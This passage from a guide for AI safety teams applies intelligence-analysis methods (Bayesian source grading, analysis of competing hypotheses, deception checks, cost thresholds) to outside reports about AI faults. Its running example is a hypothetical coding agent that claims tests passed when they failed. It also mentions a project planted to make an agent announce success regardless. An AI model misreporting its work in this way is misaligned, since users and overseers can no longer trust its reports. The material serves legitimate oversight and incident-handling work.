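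Work by David Schum, who studied evidence in law and intelligence, can help the team estimate *r*. He and his colleagues divided a witness's credibility into veracity (whether they believe what they say), objectivity (whether that belief follows the evidence and not their wishes) and observational sensitivity (how well they could observe the event). The team might estimate a 0.8 chance that the sender is honest, a 0.7 chance that an honest sender didn't just see what they expected, and a 0.55 chance that such a sender counted the failures correctly. Multiplying these gives about 0.3.

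Finally, the team sets *a* at 0.1. Users often complain that coding agents falsely claim success, so a careless or dishonest sender could easily choose this accusation.

Now imagine 10,000 cases in which a sender like this might write about an agent like this:

- The claim is true in 200 cases (2%). Reliable senders make it in 60 of these (30%). Of the other 140 senders, 14 make it by luck. That gives 74 true reports.
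- The claim is false in 9,800 cases. Reliable senders never make it. Of the 6,860 unreliable senders, 686 do.

The team would therefore receive 760 such messages, of which 74, or about 10%, would be true. One message from a stranger raises the probability of claim (a) from 2% to about 10%, but the claim is still probably false.

The same result follows from a formula. If the claim is true, the chance of the message is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, it is (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing the first by the second gives:

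likelihood ratio = 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

With *r* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1, the ratio is 1 + 0.3/0.07, or about 5.3.

In practice, most people who notice a fault never write to the company. The calculation still works if *a* is read as the ratio of two reporting rates. If one in a hundred reliable witnesses would report the fault, and one in a thousand unreliable people would allege it anyway, *a* is still 0.1.

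### An F does not prevent an estimate

The model lets a team put a number on an F grade, which Samet had told his officers was impossible. For a single report, only the average value of *r* matters, because both probabilities in the likelihood ratio change in proportion to *r*. If one grader is sure that *r* is 0.3 and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, both should arrive at an estimate of 10%.

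The second grader has to average the values of *r*, not the likelihood ratios. The ratios for *r* = 0 and *r* = 0.6 are 1 and 16, which average 8.5, and using that average would wrongly raise the estimate to 15%.

Uncertainty about *r* does matter when several senders are likely to be reliable or unreliable together. If two people independently make the claim, but both belong to a group whose members either all have an *r* of 0 or all have an *r* of 0.6, their agreement is also evidence that the group's *r* is 0.6. Their reports would raise the estimate to about 42%, compared with 36% if the two senders' reliability were unrelated.

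If *r* is close to 0, as it might be for a source graded E, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 2%. A worthless source provides no evidence for or against the claim, so the common reaction of treating the claim as less likely because of its source is a mistake. The probability should fall below its starting point only if the source tends to say the opposite of the truth.

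### Claims that few people would invent

The result depends heavily on *a*. If an unreliable sender would make this claim one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, the likelihood ratio rises to about 44 and the probability that the claim is true rises to 47%. If an unreliable sender would make it half the time, the ratio is only 1.9 and the probability is less than 4%.

Popular accusations deserve less weight than odd, specific ones. Many people believe that AI companies hide dangerous models, so a message repeating this is weak evidence. A message saying that an agent skips the last test file whenever the file's name contains an accented letter is much stronger evidence, because few people would think of inventing it.

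Tucker gives an extreme example in which an analyst asks a source for a seven-digit code, and the source can't remember it but blurts out a number. On its own, the number is almost worthless as evidence. But if a second, independent source blurts out the same one, the chance of a random match is one in ten million. If the analyst can rule out other explanations, such as the number being a well-known taxi company's phone number, the match is good evidence that the number is correct, even though neither source trusts their own answer.

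Specific claims usually have a lower *h* too, since each added detail is one more thing that has to be true. The team should lower both numbers and see which change has the greater effect. It should still be cautious about details it hasn't checked, since a language model can produce any number of them.

### A second report and a reproduction

If another unknown sender with the same values of *r* and *a* independently makes claim (a), the team multiplies the odds by 5.3 again. The table shows how different kinds of further evidence would change the estimate:

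| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the latest item | Probability of claim (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 2% |
| One message | 5.3 | 10% |
| One message and a copy of it | 1 | 10% |
| Two independent messages | 5.3 | 36% |
| One message and a successful reproduction | 18 | 66% |

A copy adds no evidence because it would appear whether or not the first message was true. Even a modest risk of copying makes the second message much weaker evidence. If there was a 10% chance from the start that the second sender would repeat the first, two messages raise the probability that the claim is true to only 22%. If that chance was 50%, they raise it to only 12%. Tracing each report to its origin can therefore change the estimate more than debating the sender's character.

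AI tools make this problem worse. Stenberg's slides on high-volume reports list duplicates as one effect, since several people run the same tools on the same code. The team can ask which tool each sender used and treat matching reports from one tool as a single source.

The ratio of 18 for a reproduction assumes that the team's first quick rerun would seem to confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If the team defines failure in advance and matches the sender's conditions, it might cut that 5% to 0.5%. This would raise the ratio to 180 and the probability from the quick rerun's 66% to 95%. Only the higher probability is close to what a credibility grade of 1 should mean.

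### How a claim changes trust in its source

The surprising claim should also lower the team's trust in the sender. Of the 760 messages in the imaginary 10,000 cases, only 60 come from reliable senders, so the claim alone reduces the chance that this sender is reliable from 30% to about 8%.

In this model, trust in a source falls whenever the prior probability of the claim (*h*) is lower than the probability that an unreliable source would make it (*a*). If the claim had already seemed 50% likely, the same message would have raised trust from 30% to 68%. The two parts of a grade therefore can't be strictly independent once the team has read the message, although NATO's instruction implies otherwise. The model allows a plausible story to raise trust in its source, as Curveball's did among the analysts who trusted him for that reason. Their mistake was to rely on plausibility instead of checking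 him, and then to use the resulting trust as support for the story.

Tucker rejects this kind of revision. He argues that a testimony's agreement with others has no bearing on its reliability, and that adversaries exploit analysts who think otherwise by flooding them with false reports that support each other. This is a real danger, but it arises because analysts mistake coordinated reports for independent ones. When the sources are independent, ignoring their agreement discards useful evidence.

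The team still has a good reason to keep the sender's letter at F for now, because downgrading everyone who sends a surprising message would punish the first person to report a new danger. Putting the reduced 8% back into the formula for the same claim would also be wrong, because the 10% already accounts for it. The letter should change when the team learns whether the claim was true. If it was true, the chance that this sender is reliable rises to 81%. If it was false, the chance falls to zero in the model, which is too harsh because reliable people make mistakes.

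### Counting the confirmation rate twice

The two methods start from different probabilities, and a team that mixes them can badly overestimate how likely a claim is to be true. A confirmation rate of 15% is the probability that a claim is true given that somebody has reported it, whereas *h* in the model is the probability before anybody reports it. If the team uses 15% as *h* and then multiplies the odds by 5.3, it counts the report as evidence twice and gets 48%.

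The team can start from the confirmation rate if it then updates only on what makes this report different from the average one. Suppose the sender supplies session identifiers that match the company's logs, and 60% of true reports but only 20% of false ones include matching identifiers. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the estimate rises from 15% to 35%. The team can also update on a successful reproduction from either starting point, since the reproduction happens after the report arrives. A reproduction with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the estimate from 15% to 76%.

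The model's 10% falls within the 7% to 15% range suggested by the curl figures. This is mildly reassuring, but the inputs are illustrative and curl is a very different subject from AI risk. A team that adjusts *r* and *a* until the model matches its own confirmation rate learns nothing new from the match.

### Are the inputs only guesses?

Nobody can measure *h*, *r* or *a* precisely for an anonymous message about a coding agent, and different values can produce very different answers. With *h* fixed at 0.02, one message gives these probabilities:

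| Chance the source is reliable (*r*) | *a* = 0.01 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 6% |

A critic could reasonably say that a method capable of returning anything from 2% to 67% only disguises the team's opinion as mathematics. The starting probability also affects the answer. With *r* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.1, increasing *h* from 0.02 to 0.1 raises the answer from 10% to 37%.

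Tucker replies that subjective judgements need not be arbitrary, because people can base them on facts and theories and give their reasons. Most sources have too short a record for a meaningful rate, so an analyst who waited for objective figures would usually have no estimate.

This justifies careful guessing but does not make the guesses accurate. The practical answer is to report a range and look for evidence that makes the disputed input matter less. If the team agrees that *a* is about 0.1 but disagrees about whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.5, its estimates run from 4% to 18%. After one successful reproduction with a ratio of 18, they run from 44% to 80%. After a second independent check of the same quality, they run from 93% to 99%, so the disagreement about the sender hardly matters.

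Across the values in the table, the choice of *a* affects the result more than the choice of *r*, yet teams are likely to spend more time discussing who the sender is. They could check *a* with little effort by reading old reports that proved false and counting how many made a similar accusation.

### Estimates for the three claims

The team can add "about 10%, range 4% to 18%" to the entry for claim (a). This is the estimated probability that the failure rate is near 30%. The weaker claim that the agent sometimes misreports its tests in this language should have its own estimate. It is much more likely to be true, since coding agents often do this.

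If claim (b), that the company knew, means that the company knew of a 30% failure rate, then (b) can't be more likely than (a), because the company could know of that rate only if it were real. The probability of (b) is therefore at most about 10%. If (b) means only that some engineer had seen a few false test reports, it could be considerably more likely.

For claim (c), the team can multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to harm, each estimated as if the earlier steps had happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hospital runs software written with the agent in this language, a 10% chance that a serious error gets past every later check, and a 50% chance that the error seriously harms patients. With the 10% for claim (a), the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, and a milder fault than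 the one in the message could also cause harm. The 10% for later checks is probably the most useful number to improve, and the team could investigate it by asking hospital software suppliers how they test their code.

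## Testing rival explanations of a report

If claim (a) has a 10% chance of being true, there is a 90% chance that something else explains the message. The company's response depends on which explanation is right, and an F3 doesn't distinguish between them. If the agent had this fault until last month, customers may still be running broken code that it wrote. If the sender's own tools caused the failures, a warning in the documentation may be enough. If somebody made up the story to delay a release, the security team needs to know.

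For questions like this, intelligence services use structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions and alternatives. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA handbook, presents them as a way to handle incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that they became a standard part of American training after the September 2001 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, when a 2004 law required analysts to use them.

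### Which reports need more than a grade

The team can settle most reports without these techniques, by running a prompt or searching a log. Artner, Girven and Bruce also learned from interviews for the research organisation RAND that many intelligence analysts find the techniques too slow for short deadlines (*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*).

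The extra work makes sense if a mistake would have serious consequences, such as withdrawing a product needlessly or ignoring a danger to patients. It also makes sense if good evidence points both ways, or if someone has a reason to mislead the company. Claim (a) meets the first two conditions. Hospitals may depend on the agent's code. Coding agents are known to claim success falsely, but no customer has complained about a failure rate near 30%.

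### Checking the team's own assumptions

A key assumptions check is the quickest of the techniques. The team writes down its current judgement, then lists every assumption that must be true for it to hold, including those that seem too obvious to mention. It then challenges each one and keeps a list of the essential ones.

Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that did this well. The paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared view. For each one, it set out the evidence on both sides and the gaps in the analysts' knowledge, and considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong. It also examined whether each assumption had once been true but no longer was.

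The team gave claim (a) a starting probability of only 2% because it assumed that customers would notice if the agent misreported its tests in 30% of long sessions. That assumption may be wrong. People use an agent partly to avoid reading test logs, and a customer who finds a bug weeks later may not connect it with the agent. If it is wrong, both the starting probability and the estimate of 10% are too low. The company could check the assumption by asking a few customers how they review the agent's work.

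### Five explanations for claim (a)

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, scores each item of evidence against every rival explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer developed it for the CIA. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations with colleagues who see the problem differently. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities.
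2. List the relevant evidence, including anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Score one item against every explanation before moving on to the next item.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations.
5. Add up the evidence against each explanation, and provisionally favour the one with the smallest total.
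6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few important items were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including those that lost.
8. Note what future observations would show that the conclusion was wrong.

Suppose the sender of the invented message now replies with ten session identifiers. The team finds all ten sessions in the company's logs and considers five explanations:

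- **Real flaw:** the current agent misreports its tests at something like the claimed rate.
- **Set-up:** the sender's tools, tasks or way of counting caused the failures or made them look far more common than they are.
- **Already fixed:** an earlier version had the flaw, but the current one doesn't.
- **Invented:** the sender or an AI tool made up the claim, perhaps for attention or a reward.
- **Planted:** somebody staged the evidence to make the company act against its own interests.

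To score a cell, the team asks how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Scores run from −2 (conflicts strongly) to +2 (fits strongly), and only negative scores count towards the total.

| Evidence | Real flaw | Set-up | Already fixed | Invented | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message is clear and detailed | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The sender is anonymous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
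| Other companies' coding agents have falsely claimed success | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The ten sessions exist, and in eight of them the agent claimed success after a test had failed | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| All ten used the sender's own test script, which prints "finished" even when a test fails | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten ran on a version that the company replaced two weeks ago | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
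| The company made no deliberate change to how the new version handles tests | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−1** | **0** | **−2** | **−2** | **−1** |

The top three rows fit all five explanations equally well, so they don't help distinguish between them, which is easy to miss without the table. The failures of other coding agents are consistent with a true report, but they also make this an obvious accusation to invent. An honest customer may stay anonymous to avoid a dispute with a supplier, so anonymity isn't evidence that the report is false.

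The session logs are the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. The team gives them one row because the identifiers and the failures come from the same ten sessions.

### What the totals leave out

The sender's set-up has the best total. It may be the right explanation, but the rest of the ranking is poor. "Invented" and "already fixed" tie at −2, even though the logs almost rule out invention and an accidental fix conflicts only mildly with two items. The old version number is some of the best evidence for "already fixed", but it doesn't affect the totals because it doesn't conflict with any of the explanations.

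A planted report ties with a real flaw for a different reason. Someone prepared to stage sessions could produce almost any evidence, so very little counts against that explanation. ACH also has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with, and elaborate fake reports to a safety team are presumably rarer than bugs.

The totals also depend on how readily a grader uses −2. If a colleague thinks the test script conflicts strongly with a real flaw, the real-flaw explanation falls to −2 and ranks below a planted report. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which three analysts agree on which evidence counts against each of two explanations and which evidence is stronger. Because they have different thresholds for a −2, one ranks the first explanation higher, one ranks the second higher and one ranks them equally.

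The table is more useful for deciding what to check next. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends that investigators of computer security incidents look for evidence that would clearly disprove one of the explanations. Here, the team could run the same standard test script in 20 long sessions on the old version and 20 on the current one. A real flaw should produce frequent false reports in both batches, and a flaw that has since gone away should produce them only in the old one. If both batches are nearly clean, the sender's set-up becomes the leading explanation.

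### Could someone have planted the report?

Analysts have a standard checklist for detecting deception, which The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits to the former intelligence analyst Randy Pherson. It covers motive, opportunity and means, past practice, whether someone could have manipulated the source, and how strong the evidence is.

To assess motive, the team asks who would gain if the company believed the message. That could be a competitor, or an attacker who wants staff to download and run the sender's project. The project could contain malicious code, so the team should open it only on an isolated machine.

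IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* treats opportunity as a question of whether the possible deceiver controls the flow of information. The sender chose which ten sessions to send, but the company keeps the logs. The sender also had the means to deceive, because anyone with an account could write a project that tells the agent to announce success whatever happens. The team can check the ten sessions for such an instruction.

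Checking past practice means finding out whether anyone has tried a similar deception before, against this company or another. Finding nothing is only weak reassurance, because the trick may be new. The question about manipulation matters most for claim (b), that an employee said the company knew. The sender may be sincere but have been told a false story by someone who only pretended to work there.

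The last item is whether the suspicious evidence agrees with evidence the sender couldn't have touched. The planned reruns would provide such untouched evidence, since the team chooses the tasks and the script.

Analysts who look for deception will find anomalies, most of which are mistakes. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) adapts ACH to detect deception and assesses anomalies caused by faulty sensors or processing separately from those caused by an enemy. A safety team can make the same distinction when it examines the two sessions out of ten in which no test had failed. The sender misreading a log is a much simpler explanation for those two sessions than deception.

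These questions work best when asked during the ordinary checks on the source and the claim. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA handbook, says that analysts too often leave deception to a separate review, which weakens their understanding of the evidence. Like NATO, it tells analysts to judge the information separately from the source, but if considering the source then changes their opinion, they should be able to explain why.

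### Arguing the other side

Devil's advocacy is named after a Roman Catholic Church official who had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how American intelligence officials tried to make it a formal role in the mid-1970s, after the surprise of the October 1973 war.

Devil's advocacy is meant for questions on which a group strongly agrees and an error would be serious. According to the online summary *Devil's Advocacy*, the advocate first sets out the group's judgement, main assumptions and evidence. They then pick the assumption that looks weakest, search for doubtful or missing evidence, and present the best case they can for a different conclusion. The group either changes its judgement or writes down why the case fails.

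Suppose the team has concluded that the sender's test script caused the failures. This conclusion suits the company, which is a good reason to have someone argue against it. That person could point out that the script printed "finished" and the agent told the user that all tests had passed, which it had no basis for saying. Other customers probably have scripts just as bad, so the set-up may have exposed a real flaw instead of creating a false one. The team would then have to find out how many customers use such scripts before closing the report.

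The evidence for devil's advocacy is mixed. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment with teams whose members each held facts the others lacked. Teams that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique did not always lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view. A group that has heard a half-hearted objection may feel it has tested its conclusion enough. A colleague who really doubts the conclusion will probably argue against it better than one assigned to do so.

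### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Intelligence services adopted ACH largely because it seemed sensible, with few tests of whether it made analysts more accurate. Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use its eight steps. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

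The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. For each tribe, the analysts knew what share of people had each of 12 features, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. They also knew which features the man had, and could assume he had told the truth. If the features are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

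Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 people to see how they had reached their answers. The main results from the two papers are:

| Measure | Used ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
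| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each feature separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate and their probabilities added up slightly better, but both differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ACH makes people's estimates worse, but it does give a team good reason to doubt that half a day's training will improve its estimates.

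Neither group did well. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average. The study's figures imply that answering 25% for every tribe would have been off by about 14 points on average, and repeating the population shares by about 10. Both groups were much further off than someone who had ignored all 12 features. This is a strong argument for starting with how common each explanation is, which ACH doesn't require.

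ACH's one clear benefit was that its users were much better at rating how useful each feature was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the untrained group. But those who rated the features well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly. A crude scoring rule discarded much of what the better raters knew about which evidence mattered.

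### Skipped steps and confirmation bias

ACH is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its central rule and counted just the evidence against each tribe. Nineteen also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues think was the better strategy because it doesn't discard relevant information. Ten analysts didn't test how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently.

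The results on confirmation bias were mixed. The trained analysts were more likely to score evidence as conflicting with a tribe as well as supporting it. But they were no more likely than the others to consider all four tribes, since nearly everyone did. When they listed future observations to watch for, 22 would have supported their conclusion, 19 would have counted against it and 27 could have done either.

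Supporters of ACH can object that real cases are messier than a puzzle that states the percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason to expect a method that fails on an easy problem to work on a hard one. That is a fair reply about the scoring, but the puzzle gave the analysts all four possible answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That is part of the purpose of ACH, and it may be the most valuable part for an AI safety team.

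Both papers come from a single experiment, so they count as one origin. In a broader critique, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) warn that structured techniques can make analysts' judgements less consistent. The tribe results support that warning, but David Mandel is an author of all three papers.

Older tests also gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments, published in 2000, in which military analysts used structured hypothesis testing. The method markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the research organisation Mitre, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no background in intelligence. That result is mildly encouraging for a company whose graders have no such background, but the experiment had only 24 participants.

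For their 2016 review, Artner and colleagues also read 63 American intelligence papers, of which 18 visibly used a structured technique. They thought those 18 considered a broader range of outcomes than the others. But they didn't check which papers turned out to be right, and a writer who chooses to develop several scenarios will naturally discuss several outcomes. All 18 were mainly about what might happen in the future. Claim (a) is about what a piece of software does now, so the review is more relevant to claim (c), the forecast about hospitals.

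### Is a written record reason enough?

Many supporters defend structured techniques by pointing out that they leave a record. A manager who disagrees with a conclusion can find the score they dispute in the table. Such a record would be valuable to an AI company, which may have to explain to a regulator or a court why it closed a report that later proved true.

The tribe experiment gives some reason for caution. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables, so a reader who trusted one of those tables would have misunderstood why the analyst chose that tribe. By contrast, all 16 untrained analysts whose working was clear enough to check reached conclusions that followed from it.

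But that leaves nine untrained analysts whose working was not clear enough. The trained analysts' tables at least let Dhami and colleagues find the mismatches, which is what a record is for. The defence is therefore sound if someone compares the conclusion with the table before the team acts on it. Otherwise, the table mainly makes a guess look rigorous. Most of the untrained analysts also drew some kind of table unprompted, so a team can have the record without adopting the scoring rule.

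### Separate estimates and an average

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy far more than training in ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, and averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of that further improvement.

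Some of this improvement has little to do with what the analysts knew. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by about as much, because the average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer to this puzzle. But averaging also helped the analysts put the tribes in the right order, which it did not do for the random answers, so the analysts did know something that their individual errors had partly hidden.

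A small team can do all this in a spreadsheet. Three people read the evidence and write down a probability for each explanation before they discuss it, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence the others. If someone's probabilities don't add up to 100%, the team divides each one by their sum. This is simpler than the adjustment Mandel and colleagues mainly used, and it worked slightly better in their data. The team then averages the three people's probabilities for each explanation.

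For claim (a), the results might look like this:

| Explanation | Person 1 | Person 2, as written | Person 2, adjusted | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 40% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Set-up | 35% | 80% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Already fixed | 15% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Invented | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Planted | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **200%** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |

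Person 2's original figures would have put the chance of a real flaw at 60%, mainly because Person 2 judged each explanation separately and was generous to all five. The analysts in the experiment made the same kind of mistake, but when they had only two options, friendly or hostile, their probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%.

All three people may still want to clear their employer, and averaging doesn't remove that shared bias. One remedy is to ask how they would have treated the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which a similar instruction made people less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. For example, if the team wouldn't accept ten sessions chosen by a customer as proof that the agent works, it shouldn't accept ten chosen by an engineer.

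A small team should therefore keep the list of explanations, the table without its totals, and the separate estimates. It can save the full set of techniques for the few reports where an error would be very serious. Listing explanations takes perhaps 15 minutes, and a language model can suggest more once people have written their own. The entry for claim (a) now gives a probability of about 30%, with individual estimates from 20% to 40%, and lists the sender's test script as the most likely alternative. It also gives the next check, the two batches of 20 sessions on the old and new versions.

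## Deciding what to do with a graded report

The entry for claim (a) now has an F3, a probability and a list of rival explanations, but the company can't decide what to do from these alone. A confirmed spelling mistake in a chatbot's menu gets a 1 and can wait for the next update. A report of broken software in hospitals may deserve attention the same day, even if it is probably false. The decision also depends on how much harm the company could prevent and how much time and money it would take to check the claim or act on it.

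### Probability, loss and cost

A simple rule combining these is that acting is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the loss it would cause. Dividing the loss caused by the loss avoided gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile.

Suppose that if claim (a) is true, bugs that the agent wrongly reported as tested will cost customers and the company $500,000 over the next few months. The company has three options:

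| Action | Cost | Loss avoided if the claim is true | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent to check the claim | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| Show the raw test results beside the agent's summary | $20,000 | $250,000 | 8% |
| Withdraw the agent until engineers find a fix | $200,000 | $500,000 | 40% |

When the message arrived, the team gave the claim about a 10% chance of being true, which makes the expected avoidable loss $50,000. That is ten times the cost of a rerun but a quarter of the cost of withdrawal, so the team should do the rerun at once and leave the agent on sale. Showing the raw results would also cost slightly less than the expected loss, but a rerun takes a day or two and could make that expense unnecessary. If the rerun confirms the fault, the probability rises to 66% and the expected loss to $330,000, which is more than withdrawal costs, so the company should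 withdraw the agent.

The sender's logs later moved the estimate to 30%, which is still too low to justify withdrawal. An equally informative rerun would then raise it to about 89%. The company would make the same decision from either starting estimate.

The 1% threshold for the rerun is too low, because a rerun prevents harm only if it leads to a withdrawal, and a quick rerun sometimes gives a false alarm. We assume, as before, that it confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If the claim has a 10% chance of being true, doing nothing has an expected cost of $50,000. Rerunning the agent, and withdrawing it only if the fault appears, costs $5,000 for the rerun, an expected $27,000 for withdrawals and an expected $5,000 for real faults that the rerun misses. The total is $37,000, so the rerun saves about $13,000. On these figures, a rerun is worthwhile above roughly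 5%. The team's estimate of 10% is above that threshold, although the bottom of its range, 4%, is not.

The calculation counts only avoidable losses. Withdrawing the agent does not fix broken code that customers have already released, so they need a warning about it. If half of the loss has occurred by the time the team finishes its checks, withdrawal can avoid only $250,000 and the threshold rises to 80%. Slow checks can therefore delay a justified withdrawal until it is no longer worthwhile.

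### Harm that money measures badly

The avoidable loss should include losses to customers and strangers. An injury to a patient from faulty software might cost the agent's maker nothing, so a company that counted only its own losses would ignore claim (c).

When writing safety rules, the US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at about $13 million. If the serious harm in claim (c) meant one death, a probability of one in 400 would give an expected loss of about $33,000. Spending $5,000 to ask hospital software suppliers how they test their code would then be reasonable, even though the claim is almost certainly false as stated.

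This kind of calculation doesn't work for a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. Nobody can defend a particular dollar figure for the harm, and the probability is usually a guess. If one grader estimates one in a million and another estimates one in ten thousand, their expected losses differ a hundredfold, and neither has a record of similar cases to support the estimate. The harm may also far exceed the company's whole value, so the company could never compensate the victims.

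A team can set a rule in advance for handling these reports. For example, a person reads every report of possible catastrophic harm, whatever its grade, on the day it arrives and starts the cheapest check that could change anyone's mind. Senior managers then review the range of estimates and the reasons for them before deciding on expensive measures.

### Floods of alarming claims

A sender can make the alleged loss as large as they like. If a message says that a model will cause $1 trillion of damage, the rule would justify a $5,000 check even at a probability of one in 200 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward. Checking a thousand such messages would cost the company $5 million. Someone could send them to exhaust the team or bury a true report, but curl's experience with AI-written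 reports shows that a flood can also come from people who mean no harm.

To limit the damage, the team should set the severity itself, based on the mechanism the report describes and not on how alarming the language is. It should run one check per distinct claim, however many messages repeat it. Vague predictions of disaster should barely raise the team's probability estimate, because they are easy to invent. The team can start by taking a minute to ask the sender for one detail that the company can look up, such as a session identifier.

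The team may still need a weekly limit on how many reports from unknown senders it checks. It should then choose some of the remaining reports at random, so that a flood of messages can't crowd out every low-key one from a stranger. A limit will sometimes delay a true warning, but without a limit the team could be too busy to notice the warning at all.

### A routing table

The table below turns these points into a routine. The team chooses the row by how bad the harm would be if the claim were true, and the column by the claim's credibility number.

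| Harm if true | Graded 1 or 2 | Graded 3 or 6 | Graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor:** annoying or easily reversed | The product team fixes it in its normal work | Check if it takes under an hour; otherwise group it with similar reports | Record it and reopen it if a second origin appears |
| **Serious:** injury or large financial loss | A manager decides on warnings or withdrawal the same day | Start a check within two working days | Do one cheap check within two weeks |
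| **Catastrophic:** many deaths or loss of control of a model | Senior managers and lawyers meet at once | Start a check and tell a senior manager the same day | A second person regrades it the same day, then does one cheap check |

The source's letter does not appear in the table, so a report from an unknown source goes to the same place as any other report with that number. The letter affects how the team checks the claim. With a B, a phone call may settle what the source saw. With an F or an E, the team should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the sender's word. A 6 shares a column with a 3 because a claim that nobody can yet judge needs investigation, whereas a 4 or 5 means somebody has found a reason for doubt.

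Nobody has tested this table, and the time limits are only suggestions for a small team. It also leaves out the cost of checking, so a very expensive check needs the calculation above.

Claim (a) is serious and graded 3, so the rerun should start within two working days. Claim (c) goes in the same cell, and its check is the enquiry to hospital suppliers. Claim (b) is about what the company's own staff knew, so someone outside the product team should handle it.

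Some reports also concern other companies. Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in others, and they propose a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. No such body handles claim (a) for the company, so if the rerun confirms the fault, the team should consider telling other makers of coding agents. The report's sender may not know whom to contact. Eight of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared coordinate with other organisations in some way.

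### What to tell the sender

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that companies are unclear about anonymity, publication and what happens to a report after it arrives. That uncertainty may discourage people from reporting, but a team can remove much of it with four short messages.

The company sends the first reply within a day or two of receiving the report. It gives a reference number, says when the sender will next hear from the company and explains whether they may publish in the meantime. The second reply contains the questions that came up during grading, such as how many sessions the 30% figure is based on. It need not mention the F grade, which would not help the sender answer them.

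After the check, the team tells the sender what it did as well as what it found. "We ran 20 sessions on the current version with our own test script and saw no false reports" is more useful than "We could not reproduce this" because the sender can reply that the fault was in the older version, or that reproducing it requires a different script. In its last message, the company gives its decision. If it closes the report, it should explain why and say what new evidence would reopen it.

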